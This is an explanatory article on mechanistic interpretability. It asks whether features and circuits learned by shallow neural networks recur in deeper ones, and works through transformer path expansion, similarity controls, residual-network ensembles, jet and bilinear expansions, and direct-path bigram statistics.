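# Do the features of shallow networks recur inside deeper networks trained on the same task?

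## What counts as a shallow network's feature recurring in a deeper one?

A neural network is a chain of simple mathematical operations, arranged in layers, whose numerical settings are learned from examples. Its depth is the number of layers. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out, part by part, what a trained network computes. The work is slow, and researchers do much of it on very small networks. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) analyzed language models with at most two layers, although OpenAI's GPT-3 already had 96. They hoped to find simple patterns that would also apply to larger models.

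The plan works only if something carries over. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, spell out the alternative: if different networks do not learn similar things from similar tasks, small models may still teach some general principles, but the field should shift its effort to automated methods that can interpret large models directly. Depth is one of the most obvious ways in which the small models differ from the large ones. A network with many layers can build up in stages what a shallow one has to compute almost at once, so nothing guarantees that training will lead it to the shallow solution, or leave that solution in a recognisable place. Recurrence is the reappearance in a deeper network of something a shallower one learned on the same task. (The word has no connection here with "recurrent" networks, which reuse their layers.)

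### The parts of a transformer

Much of the evidence comes from transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A learned table called the embedding maps each token to a vector, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The network's weights are all the numbers it learns in training, including those in this table, and they stay fixed once training ends. Its activations are the numbers it computes from each input.

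Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream. A layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. A standard transformer layer does this twice, once with attention and once with an MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron"):

stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

Apart from a normalisation step that rescales the vector, the stream at the top of the network is therefore the original embedding plus everything the layers have added. Because of this additive structure, one can also multiply the whole network out into a sum of routes from input to output, which is called path expansion.

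Attention consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head moves information between positions. It scores how relevant each available token is to the current one, converts the scores into proportions that sum to one, and uses these as weights to add a mix of information from those tokens to the current position. An MLP block processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. A common nonlinear function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

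The unembedding matrix converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A further step turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. A transformer without any layers would consist of only the embedding and unembedding. Its predictions would depend only on the current token, so at best it could reproduce bigram statistics, which give the probability of each next token given the current one.

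A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, usually as a direction in its activations. For example, one combination of numbers in the residual stream might grow whenever the text is in French. A component is any part of the network that researchers can examine alone, such as an attention head, an MLP block or a whole layer. A circuit is a set of components or features, along with the connections between them, that carries out a computation. Researchers ablate a component by removing it, or by replacing its output with something uninformative such as zeros or an average, to see what stops working.

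### Three comparisons that look alike

People who say that a deep network "still contains" the shallow solution may have any of three experiments in mind.

The most direct experiment is to train a shallow network and a deep one separately on the same task, then search the deep network for the features the shallow one learned. It is also the most awkward to carry out, because the two networks share no weights and nothing indicates in advance which layers of the deep network should correspond to which parts of the shallow one.

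One can also compare a component inside a deep network with the same component trained on its own. The clearest example is the direct path, which runs from embedding to unembedding and skips every layer. Trained alone, it is a complete zero-layer model that approximates bigram statistics. Every larger transformer also contains this product of two matrices, but Elhage and colleagues note that other parts of a larger model predict some of the bigram statistics too, so the direct path learns roughly what remains. A component can therefore have the same architecture in both settings but different weights, because training fits it to whatever the rest of the network doesn't already do.

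The remaining experiment involves a single trained network. A researcher picks a subset of a deep network's parameters, sets the others to zero and runs what is left. If this subnetwork performs the task, the deep network contains a smaller solution. The experiment doesn't show whether a shallow network trained from scratch would learn the same solution, or whether the full deep network relies on it.

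Only separate training tests recurrence directly. The other two experiments provide indirect evidence, and one experiment can give a positive result even when another gives a negative one.

### Same behaviour, same information, same computation

The idea of two networks matching is also ambiguous. Findings for and against convergence between networks can look contradictory, and *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) points out that the studies differ drastically in what they accept as equivalent. It helps to distinguish three standards. Behavioural recurrence requires the same outputs for the same inputs. Representational recurrence requires the same information in the activations. Mechanistic recurrence requires the same computation in the weights, with the same intermediate quantities built and combined in the same way.

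Two networks can give the same outputs even though their hidden units compute different features. An example small enough to check by hand is the function XOR ("exclusive or"), which takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Network A computes it by adding two hidden units, ReLU(x − y) and ReLU(y − x). Network B uses the hidden units ReLU(x + y) and ReLU(x + y − 1), and subtracts twice the second from the first.

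| Input (x, y) | Hidden units of A | Hidden units of B | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 0 |

A and B give the same output on every row, but they compute it differently. A has one unit that detects "x without y" and another that detects "y without x", whereas B has one unit that counts the ones and another that detects "both". Their hidden units also carry different information. A's take the same values for (0, 0) and (1, 1), whereas B's distinguish those two inputs but take the same values for (1, 0) and (0, 1). So behavioural recurrence implies neither of the other two. The networks can also give different outputs on inputs outside the training set. For example, given (2, 0), A returns 2 and B returns 0.

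Even a single trained network may not have a single mechanism. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, then enumerated every subnetwork and ran each one alone. Eighty-five of them computed XOR perfectly. On average, each of the 85 had more than 500 consistent interpretations of its units as logic gates. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates.

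If both the shallow and the deep network contain hundreds of circuits that can perform the task, a determined search can probably find a matching pair, and the match will be weak evidence of recurrence. Méloux and colleagues studied toy networks on toy tasks and accept that language models may behave differently, though they put the burden of proof on those who expect the problem to vanish with scale. Anyone claiming mechanistic recurrence must at least state the criterion they used to select the circuit in each network before comparing the two.

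Shared information also does not establish a shared mechanism. *What, Where, and How* (2026) compared two models of computer code across two languages. The models were similar in which concepts had dedicated circuits, but differed in where in the network the processing took place and how the circuits built up from layer to layer. With only two models, the study cannot determine whether training data, architecture or random initialisation caused these differences.

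*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, ranks these standards differently. It treats convergence on the same algorithm as the weaker claim and convergence on the same internal representation as the stronger one. The two rankings are compatible because they describe "the same algorithm" at different levels of detail. For example, two networks may both add numbers by rotating angles but store the angles in unrelated directions. Mechanistic recurrence in the demanding sense requires that the intermediate quantities and the weights connecting them correspond.

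### Controls

Suppose someone reports that 55 per cent of the features in a two-layer network have a counterpart in a twelve-layer one. That number is impossible to interpret on its own.

A claim that features recur across depths first needs a seed baseline, which is the match between two networks of the same architecture that differ only in their random initialisation. If two two-layer networks match each other at 60 per cent, then a 55 per cent match across depths is close to the most we could expect. If they match at 95 per cent, the same 55 per cent means that depth has changed the features a great deal. Deep networks may vary more or less between seeds than shallow ones, so the baseline should cover both depths.

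The comparison also depends on how the two networks are aligned. The residual stream has no preferred axes, because rotating it, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), which examined a two-layer transformer and the small language model Pythia-70m, reports that networks trained from two different seeds learn the same features, but that the features' directions match only after a suitable rotation. A researcher who compares raw directions could therefore attribute to depth a mismatch that also appears between networks with identical architectures.

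An untrained network is the baseline for judging recurrence, because layers with random weights still preserve much of the information in their input, and many methods will find structure in it. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a language model with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and a simple classifier trained on its activations predicted better than chance whether a sentence was positive or negative. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, report a similar problem with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. In many settings, the usual quality scores were about the same for trained and random transformers. If a feature recurs equally well in an untrained deep network, its recurrence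 is evidence about the input or the method, not about learning.

Depth by itself also inflates similarity scores. A two-layer network has eight pairs of layers to compare with a four-layer network and 96 with a 48-layer one, so the best pair will tend to score higher by chance. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, treat both width and depth as confounders of this kind. To correct for them, they shuffle the inputs of one network, so that its activations for one sentence are paired with the other network's activations for an unrelated sentence, and recompute the score many times. They count only the excess over the shuffled scores as similarity. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses 500 shuffles for each pair of models and applies each shuffle to all of a model's layers together, so that the chance score, like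 the real one, comes from the best of all the layer pairs.

The relevant comparison for a circuit is a random component of equal size. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a proposed circuit reproduces the model's behaviour better than random circuits do, and whether removing it does more damage than removing a random one. This standard is easy to meet, and a circuit can far exceed it while accounting for little of what a larger model does. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) studied Pythia language models of increasing size and isolated a core of connections shared by circuits found under varying input conditions. The core beat random sets of the same number of connections by a factor of at least 209. Yet it recovered about 71 per cent of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model and under 14 per cent in Pythia-1.4b, which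 has some twenty times as many parameters.

The last control is causal. A matching feature in the deep network may be a by-product that nothing downstream uses, and no similarity score will reveal this. Barez and colleagues define two quantities that help:

necessity = 1 − (performance with the component ablated ÷ performance of the intact model)

sufficiency = performance with everything else ablated ÷ performance of the intact model

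They also recommend an interchange test, which transplants a component's activations from one input to another and checks that the output changes accordingly. To show recurrence, the test has to succeed in both networks. If a feature drives the output of a two-layer network but not that of a twelve-layer one, the deeper network contains the same information but doesn't use it. An ablation that doesn't change the output is harder to interpret, because large networks often contain redundant pathways that compensate when one is missing. A component can therefore contribute to the output of the intact network and still appear unnecessary.

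### The universality hypothesis and the narrower question of depth

Most research on recurrence descends from a broader conjecture that became known as the universality hypothesis: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." It was the third of three deliberately speculative claims that Olah, Cammarata and colleagues made in *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay on image-recognition networks. They admitted that their evidence was anecdotal. They had found detectors for curves, and for boundaries between fine and coarse texture, in four well-known vision networks: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50.

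Olah and colleagues also said that better evidence would require researchers to characterise several features carefully, show that the same features form in many models, and then show that the same pattern of weights connects them in each. Correlated activity would not be enough, because a detector for fur texture and a detector for dogs' bodies will fire on many of the same pictures despite being importantly different features. If the hypothesis held in its strongest form, they imagined something like a periodic table of visual features. If it mostly failed, researchers would have to concentrate on a few socially important models and hope that those models stopped changing every year.

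Chughtai and colleagues later divided the hypothesis in two. Strong universality holds that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality holds only that models share common principles, which each model implements through somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) review the wider literature and find a general trend towards similar representations across initialisations, widths and architectures. They add that the extent of this trend is not fully known and depends crucially on how similarity is measured.

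The question about depth is narrower, because only the number of layers should vary. The task and training data are held fixed, and ideally so are the width and training procedure. The four vision networks in *Zoom In* differ in depth, but they also differ in so many other ways that their agreement is little evidence about the effect of depth. Recurrence also runs in one direction, whereas universality is symmetrical, since two models either share a feature or they don't. Recurrence requires only that the deeper network contain the features the shallower one learned. The deeper network may also learn many features that the shallower one never could, and these don't count against recurrence.

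## How can a deep network be rewritten as a sum of shallower paths?

A deep network with a residual stream always contains shallower networks in a narrow, algebraic sense. Path expansion separates them as terms in a sum. The sum is exact for some architectures and leaves a remainder for others. In both cases, the algebra does not determine what values the terms will have after training.

### Multiplying out a linear network

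In the smallest case, the stream is a single number x. Layer 1 adds a₁ times x to the stream, and layer 2 adds a₂ times whatever the stream then holds. The output is

(1 + a₂)(1 + a₁)x = (1 + a₁ + a₂ + a₂a₁)x

Each of the four terms on the right is a path through the network. The 1 skips both layers, a₁ passes through layer 1 only, a₂ passes through layer 2 only, and a₂a₁ passes through both. If a₁ = 0.5 and a₂ = 0.2, the layers multiply the input by 1.5 and then by 1.2, for a total factor of 1.8. The four paths add up to the same factor, since 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.8.

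A one-layer network with the same a₁ computes (1 + a₁)x, and both of its terms appear in the two-layer sum. At any depth, adding a layer on top keeps every existing path and adds a copy of each that also passes through the new layer. A network with L layers therefore has 2^L paths, and deleting any one layer removes half of them.

In a realistic network the stream is a vector and each linear layer is a matrix. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, write the general result as a sum over all subsets S of the layers:

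output = Σ_S U (product of the matrices A_j for the layers j in S) E × input

Here E is the embedding and U the unembedding. Later layers go on the left in each product because matrix multiplication depends on order. The empty subset gives UE, the direct path. Most paths pass through roughly half the layers. A ten-layer network has 1,024 paths: one skips every layer, ten pass through a single layer, and 252 pass through exactly five.

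### Attention-only transformers

Elhage and colleagues applied this expansion to transformers without MLP blocks. They also set aside biases and normalisation, which they regarded as minor complications.

With no layers, the model is the product W_U W_E of the unembedding and embedding matrices. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this product is a table of 2.5 billion logits, one for each pair of current token and possible next token.

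Adding one attention layer adds one term per head. A head's operation has two separable parts. The attention pattern A_h(i, j) is the proportion of head h's attention that position i gives to position j. The matrix W_OV, which is the product of the head's value and output matrices, turns the vector read at j into the vector written at i. If we hold the patterns fixed, everything else is linear, and the network multiplies out to

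logits at position i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A_h(i, j) W_U W_OV^h W_E t_j

where t_i stands for the token at position i. A model with 12 heads thus has 13 terms, namely the direct path and one for each head. To hold the patterns fixed in practice, a researcher runs the model once to record them, then runs it again with the recorded patterns forced into place. The second run is linear in the tokens.

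Each head's term comes with two more vocabulary-by-vocabulary tables. The QK ("query-key") circuit, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, gives an attention score for every pair of a current token and an earlier token. The OV ("output-value") circuit, W_U W_OV W_E, gives how much attending to an earlier token changes the logit of every possible next token. Together, they describe skip-trigrams. For example, if the current token is "in" and the head attends to an earlier "keep", the logit of "mind" rises.

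Splitting the pattern between two tables causes errors. A single head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because neither table contains all three tokens. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in one-layer models.

With two layers of 12 heads, the product has 13 × 13 = 169 terms. One is the direct path and 24 are single heads, just as in a one-layer model. The other 144 are what Elhage and colleagues call virtual attention heads, each of which combines a first-layer head with a second-layer head:

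A_h2 A_h1 (mixing positions) with W_U W_OV^h2 W_OV^h1 W_E (transforming vectors)

For instance, if both heads attend to the previous token, the virtual head copies information from two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend one token back but not heads that attend two back, and suggest that virtual heads may already copy information from that position.

### Three kinds of composition

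A second-layer head reads from the stream after the first-layer heads have written to it. It uses the stream to compute a query at the current position, and a key and a value at every available position. The dot product of the query and a key is the attention score, which determines how much of the corresponding value the head moves. An earlier head can therefore influence a later one by changing its query, keys or values, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-, K- and V-composition respectively.

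V-composition produces the virtual heads. When one head moves information that another has already moved, the two moves combine into one, so the result has its own attention pattern and OV circuit and adds its own term to the logits.

Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, and they do not split up in the same way. After the first layer, the stream is a sum of 13 parts (the embedding and 12 head outputs). The raw attention score multiplies a stream on the query side by a stream on the key side, so it expands into a sum of 169 terms. But softmax, the function that converts scores to proportions, exponentiates the total score for each position and divides by the sum over all positions. If two paths contribute 1 and 2 to a position's score, its weight before the division is e³, or about 20.1. Exponentiating the two contributions separately and adding them gives only about 10.1.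 Because the paths' effects multiply, the attention pattern can't be divided into separate shares for each path.

This complicates the claim that a two-layer model contains a one-layer model. In the expansion of the logits, the term for a single second-layer head looks exactly like a term from a one-layer model, because the values pass through only that head. But the head's attention pattern may depend on first-layer heads. Induction heads, for example, rely on K-composition with a head that attends to the previous token, and Elhage and colleagues found them only in models with at least two attention layers.

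### Measuring what the longer paths contribute

Virtual heads exist only in the expanded equations, so a researcher cannot switch them off directly. Computing every term separately would be very slow, and the number of terms grows exponentially with depth. Elhage and colleagues found a faster procedure that adds paths in order of length.

1. Run the model normally and record every attention pattern. All later runs use these patterns.
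2. Run it again. Save what each head computes, but add zeros to the stream in its place. The prediction now comes from the direct path alone.
3. Run it again. Let each head add the output saved in the previous run, and save its newly computed output for the next one. The saved outputs came from heads that had only the embeddings to read, so this run includes the single-head terms but no virtual heads.
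4. Repeat. Each further run admits paths that are one head longer.

The one-number network shows why this works. Its input is 1, and as before a₁ = 0.5 and a₂ = 0.2.

| Run | Layer 1 adds | Layer 2 adds | Output | Paths included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | Direct path |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.7 | Up to one layer |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.8 | Up to two layers |

In run 3, layer 2 adds the 0.2 it computed in run 2, when the stream held only the input. During run 3 it reads a stream of 1.5 and computes 0.3, which it adds in run 4. The successive outputs differ by 0.7 and then 0.1, the totals for the one-layer and two-layer paths.

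In a language model, each drop in loss, a measure of prediction error, as longer paths are included measures what those paths add to the shorter ones. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues studied, virtual heads reduced the loss very little. Most of the reduction beyond the direct path came from single heads, especially those in the second layer. Elhage and colleagues warned that virtual heads may matter much more in larger models, where the number of pairs of heads grows with the square of the depth and the number of triples with its cube.

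Because every run uses the intact model's attention patterns, the procedure tests only V-composition. It counts any benefit the second-layer heads get from Q- and K-composition as part of their single-head terms. Elhage and colleagues later found that a bug had distorted their diagram of composition between heads, and that the model had more composition than they first reported. The bug affected no other figure, so it does not change the ablation result.

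### Residual networks as ensembles of shallow ones

*Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) proposed viewing a residual network as a collection of paths, before the idea was applied to transformers. The paper used this view to explain a puzzling difference between image classifiers. Removing any one layer from VGG, a conventional 15-layer network, reduced its accuracy to chance, but removing almost any one of the 54 modules in a 110-layer residual network made no noticeable difference to its accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

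Veit and colleagues explained that deleting any layer of VGG breaks its only path from input to output, while deleting one module from the residual network leaves half of its 2⁵⁴ paths intact. They found that error rose smoothly as they deleted more modules, and also as they shuffled the modules into orders not used in training. An ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are combined, also degrades gradually as it loses members.

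Veit and colleagues then asked which paths training relies on. More than 95 per cent of the paths pass through 19 to 35 modules, but the gradient, which determines how each weight changes, shrinks roughly exponentially with the number of modules it passes through. They multiplied the number of paths of each length by the gradient that one such path carries, and found that almost all of the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 modules, which make up 0.45 per cent of the total. To check this, they trained a network from scratch using a random 23 of its 54 modules in each batch, which centres the path lengths on 11.5 modules. Its error was 5.96 per cent, against 6.10 per cent for ordinary training, a difference that was not statistically significant.

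These experiments all used deep networks, so they test recurrence only indirectly. Even the network trained on short paths contained 54 modules, and different batches trained different combinations of them.

The algebra also needs care. With nonlinear modules f₁ and f₂, two steps of a residual network give

y₂ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))

The last term doesn't split into f₂(y₀) + f₂(f₁(y₀)), so unrolling the network this way gives one term per module, not one per path. Chen and colleagues point out that the number of terms therefore grows only linearly with depth in the forward computation, although it does grow exponentially in the gradient.

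*Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) uses that exact version. A network's Jacobian is the matrix that describes how a small change in its input changes its output. For a residual network with L modules, it is a product of L factors of the form (identity + βJ), where J is the Jacobian of one module and β scales that module's output. The product expands into 2^L paths, which Everett groups by length. In networks of 48 feedforward blocks with random initial weights, short paths dominated to a degree that depended on how strong the blocks were relative to the skip connections. With weak blocks, the network behaves like an ensemble of individual layers, while strong blocks make the layers work in sequence but collapse the gradient into a few directions. Theorists often recommend shrinking β to 1/√L, which favours even shorter paths, but many leading language models use β = 1.

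Everett's expansion is exact for any differentiable module, but it describes only small changes around one input. Each J depends on the state of the stream at that point, and therefore on all the layers below it, including those the path skips. So the paths are separate terms in a sum, but they are not independent networks. Veit's picture is still used, however. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (2026) treats language models as implicit ensembles of shallower subnetworks and searches for the routes a model needs to reproduce its own predictions.

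### Tokens compete for attention

Even in a one-layer attention-only model, the expansion is linear only because we fix the attention patterns. Elhage and colleagues described such a model as an ensemble of a bigram model and several skip-trigram models, whose entries we can read from the QK and OV tables. A small counterexample from the later debate shows how this description can fail.

A toy language has only four strings, all equally common: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. When the model reaches Q, it has to predict the last letter. The answer is T after AC or BD and F after AD or BC, so the task is XOR. Knowing only the first letter or only the second leaves T and F equally likely.

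No sum of bigrams and skip-trigrams can solve this. Such a model adds a fixed score for each earlier letter (a, b, c or d) to a constant q for Q, then predicts T if the total is positive and F if it is negative. It gets the T strings right only if a + c + q and b + d + q are both positive, and the F strings right only if a + d + q and b + c + q are both negative. But both pairs add up to a + b + c + d + 2q, which cannot be positive and negative at once.

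A one-layer transformer with two heads can solve the task. At Q, head 1 gives B a very high attention score, C and D a middling one, and A and Q a very low one. Its OV circuit raises T when the head attends to C, raises F when it attends to D, and does nothing when it attends to B. Head 2 swaps the scores of A and B, and its OV circuit raises F for C and T for D.

| String | Head 1 | Head 2 | Prediction |
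|---|---|---|---|
| ACQT | Attends to C, raises T | Attends to A, no effect | T |
| ADQF | Attends to D, raises F | Attends to A, no effect | F |
| BCQF | Attends to B, no effect | Attends to C, raises F | F |
| BDQT | Attends to B, no effect | Attends to D, raises T | T |

The solution works because attention proportions must sum to one. When B is present, it receives nearly all of head 1's attention, so the head responds little to C or D. Head 1's tables do contain the skip-trigram "C … Q → T", but whether it has any effect depends on B, which isn't part of that entry.

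Elhage and colleagues had acknowledged in an aside that the attention pattern depends on all the available tokens. Defenders of the skip-trigram reading can also reply that it survives if skip-trigrams are treated as competing for attention. The scores in the QK table determine which of them wins, so the tables still hold everything needed to work out the model's behaviour. That is true, but it is a weaker claim than the original, because one can no longer interpret an entry by itself, and knowing which entries matter requires knowing which tokens tend to occur together in real text. Likewise, finding the same skip-trigram in the tables of a shallow and a deep model does not show that it affects both models' predictions in the same contexts, because its competitors may differ.

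### MLP blocks, normalisation and the remainder

MLP blocks hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, but their activation functions prevent us from expanding the network into separate paths through them. With ReLU, for example, inputs of 3 and −2 from two different paths give ReLU(3 − 2) = 1 if we add them first, but ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) = 3 if we process them separately. The steps before and after the activation function are still linear. Elhage and colleagues show that we can trace how each token and head in a one-layer model contributes to a neuron's input, and how the neurons of the last MLP block affect the logits.

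Layer normalisation causes a milder problem. Its linear steps can merge into neighbouring weights. Its remaining step divides the whole vector at a position by one number, which scales all paths through that step by the same factor. But that number changes with the input and from layer to layer, so it is hard to compare the importance of paths through different layers.

Chen and colleagues designed jet expansion to continue past these obstacles. A Taylor polynomial approximates a smooth function using its value and derivatives at one point, the centre. A jet is a Taylor polynomial cut off at some order k and treated as a function in its own right. For the two-module network above, the difficulty is the term f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)), which mixes two contributions. Jet expansion approximates f₂ once with y₀ as the centre and once with f₁(y₀), then takes a weighted average of the two. One part of the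 average stands for the route through module 2 alone, the other for the route through both modules. The same step, applied to the final normalisation, completes the paths to the output. Everything the approximation misses goes into a remainder:

network output = sum of path terms + remainder

This equation always holds, because the remainder is by definition the difference between the two sides.

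Suppose that f₂ squares its input and that the two contributions are 1 and 2. They sum to 3, so the correct output is 3² = 9. Jets of order zero use only the values of f₂ at the centres 1 and 2. These values are 1 and 4, which average 2.5 and leave a remainder of 6.5. Jets of order one also use the slopes. They give 5 from the first centre and 8 from the second, which average 6.5 and leave a remainder of 2.5. At order two the remainder is zero.

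Squaring is an easy case because it is a polynomial of order two. For other functions, higher orders may not help. The function 1/(1 + x) equals 1/3 at x = 2, but its jets centred on 0 give 1, −1, 3 and −5 there as the order rises from zero to three. Chen and colleagues say that in general we cannot expect the remainder to vanish. The method's guarantee concerns centres close to the point of interest, but in a trained network they may be far apart. They therefore describe jet expansion as a way to rewrite a network rather than approximate it, and leave the size of the remainder to be determined by experiment. The rewriting also isn't unique, because it depends on the order, the centres and the weights in the average.

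In tests on several GPT models with 100 sentences, the average cosine similarity between the sum of the path terms and each model's true logits was close to 1. This gives only limited support for shallow paths, because the centres were the outputs of whole blocks, or the stream after a given layer, as computed by the full model. Each term therefore already included the computation of the layers below. Other choices of centre do isolate shallow paths. With the embedding as the only centre, the method produces a table of word pairs from a large model's weights, without any text.

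### Networks that expand exactly

Another option is to change the architecture so that there is no remainder. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, proposed replacing the usual MLP activation with a bilinear layer, which multiplies the input by two different matrices and then multiplies the two results together entry by entry:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

If the input is a sum of two contributions, p + q, this becomes

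(Wp ⊙ Vp) + (Wp ⊙ Vq) + (Wq ⊙ Vp) + (Wq ⊙ Vq)

With p = 1, q = 2 and both matrices equal to 1, the layer squares its input, and the four terms 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 add up to exactly its output, 9. However, each term now corresponds to a pair of paths, and the two middle terms depend on both paths. Sharkey wrote out the full expansion for a one-layer transformer with attention and a bilinear MLP. With 12 heads, it has 13 terms that bypass the MLP and 169 that go through it. The attention patterns still come from softmax, so the expansion treats them as fixed.

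Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, used this structure to extract features from weights without running the model. For any chosen output, a bilinear layer reduces to a symmetric matrix that lists how strongly each pair of inputs interacts. The eigenvectors of this matrix are input directions vᵢ that don't interact with one another, so the output is simply

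output = Σᵢ λᵢ (vᵢ · x)²

where λᵢ is the weight of direction i. In a classifier of handwritten digits, a handful of directions per digit did nearly all the work, and many resembled pen strokes. Across training runs, the top directions had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, and larger models generally agreed more closely. These figures are a seed baseline for networks with one bilinear layer, and Pearce and colleagues did not use them for a comparison across depths.

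Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, show that a stack of bilinear layers also unfolds into a tree, in which each layer takes two copies of the layer below. Each layer doubles the highest power of the input, so L layers compute a polynomial of degree up to 2^L. Appending a constant 1 to the input lets the polynomial include lower powers, much as a skip connection does. The stack forms a tensor network, which is a large multidimensional array of coefficients stored as many small connected pieces. Researchers can use linear algebra to analyze all its layers together.

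Dooms and colleagues applied this analysis to a three-layer classifier of photographed house numbers and found that the network was effectively shallower than its architecture. Interactions with the constant made up about 90 per cent of the strength of the first two layers, so these layers were mostly adding inputs together. Only the third layer relied heavily on products of features. About 70 per cent of the internal dimensions could be discarded without losing accuracy. Analyzing one layer at a time missed most of this structure. By that method, the network appeared to use 83 to 229 dimensions at each stage, compared with 2 to 13 in the joint analysis.

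Making a whole transformer a polynomial also requires replacing softmax. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) replace it with the product of two linear attention patterns, so that Q- and K-composition expand exactly too. Their tensor similarity score compares two such models using only their weights, and equals 1 only if the models' outputs agree on every possible input, up to a constant factor. A score of 1 therefore establishes behavioural recurrence more firmly than any set of test inputs could. It does not establish mechanistic recurrence, because the score by design ignores how a function is spread over neurons or layers. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues suggest scoring individual paths next, which would come closer to testing mechanistic recurrence.

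The main limitation is that none of these exact methods applies directly to most leading models, which use other nonlinearities. Replacing those with ones the methods can handle seems to reduce performance only modestly so far. The stacked bilinear classifiers were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than ReLU networks of the same depth. In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Logan Riggs (2026) trained language models with 500 million parameters and found that the polynomial version needed about 4 per cent more data to reach the same loss. Because the comparison had flaws, Riggs estimates that the polynomial version could be anywhere from 15 per cent worse to 10 per cent better.

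### The same term, a different value

An exact expansion does not show whether a shallow network's features recur in a deeper one. Suppose we train the one-number network to multiply its input by 1.8. With one layer, the only solution is a₁ = 0.8. With two layers, any pair that satisfies (1 + a₂)(1 + a₁) = 1.8 is a solution. If both numbers start at zero, gradient descent, the standard training method, changes them equally and stops when each is about 0.34. The term a₁ exists in both networks, but its value is smaller in the deeper one because layer 2 provides part of the scaling.

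Another solution is a₁ = 2 and a₂ = −0.4, for which the four paths contribute 1, 2, −0.4 and −0.8. The path through layer 1 alone is the largest, but the two paths through layer 2 cancel more than half of it. Neither the presence of a term nor its size is enough to show that the deep network has kept the shallow solution. The same is true of a transformer's direct path, and only measurement can show how closely that path still resembles a table of bigrams in a deep model.

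## Do the word-pair statistics of a model with no layers reappear in large language models?

Bigram statistics are the easiest shallow solution to look for in a deep model, because we can calculate them in advance by counting how often each token follows another in the training text. A transformer with no layers can do no better than to predict from these counts. Few other shallow networks have an ideal solution that we can write down without training them.

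### The direct path, alone and in company

For each current token a, training a zero-layer model minimises the average of −log q(b | a) over the tokens b that follow a in the text, where q is the model's predicted probability. The average is lowest when q(b | a) equals the observed frequency P(b | a). Because softmax exponentiates the logits, the best logits are

entry of W_U W_E for a followed by b = log P(b | a) + c_a

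The constant c_a can take any value, because it cancels when softmax divides by the total. If "same" follows "the" ten times as often as "cat" does, their logits after "the" should differ by log 10, or about 2.3.

A real model can only approximate this table because it has too few parameters to store every entry. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and vectors of 768 numbers, the two matrices hold about 77 million parameters, while the table has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare this to early word embeddings, many of which amount to a compressed table of log-likelihoods.

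In a larger transformer, the direct path should hold only what the other paths leave over, which Elhage and colleagues call a "residual". In their experience, it often covers pairs that no general grammatical rule describes, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". A layer that has learned where nouns tend to go can help predict thousands of pairs, but it won't help predict that "Obama" follows "Barack".

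Suppose that in the training text, B follows some token about 20 times as often as C does, which is a log-odds of 3.0. If the direct path is the only path, it has to learn all 3.0. If an MLP path supplies 2.2, the direct path needs only 0.8. The model's prediction is the same in both cases, but someone who read only the direct path of the larger model would infer odds of about 2 to 1. If the MLP path supplied 3.5, the direct path would need −0.5 and would appear to favour C.

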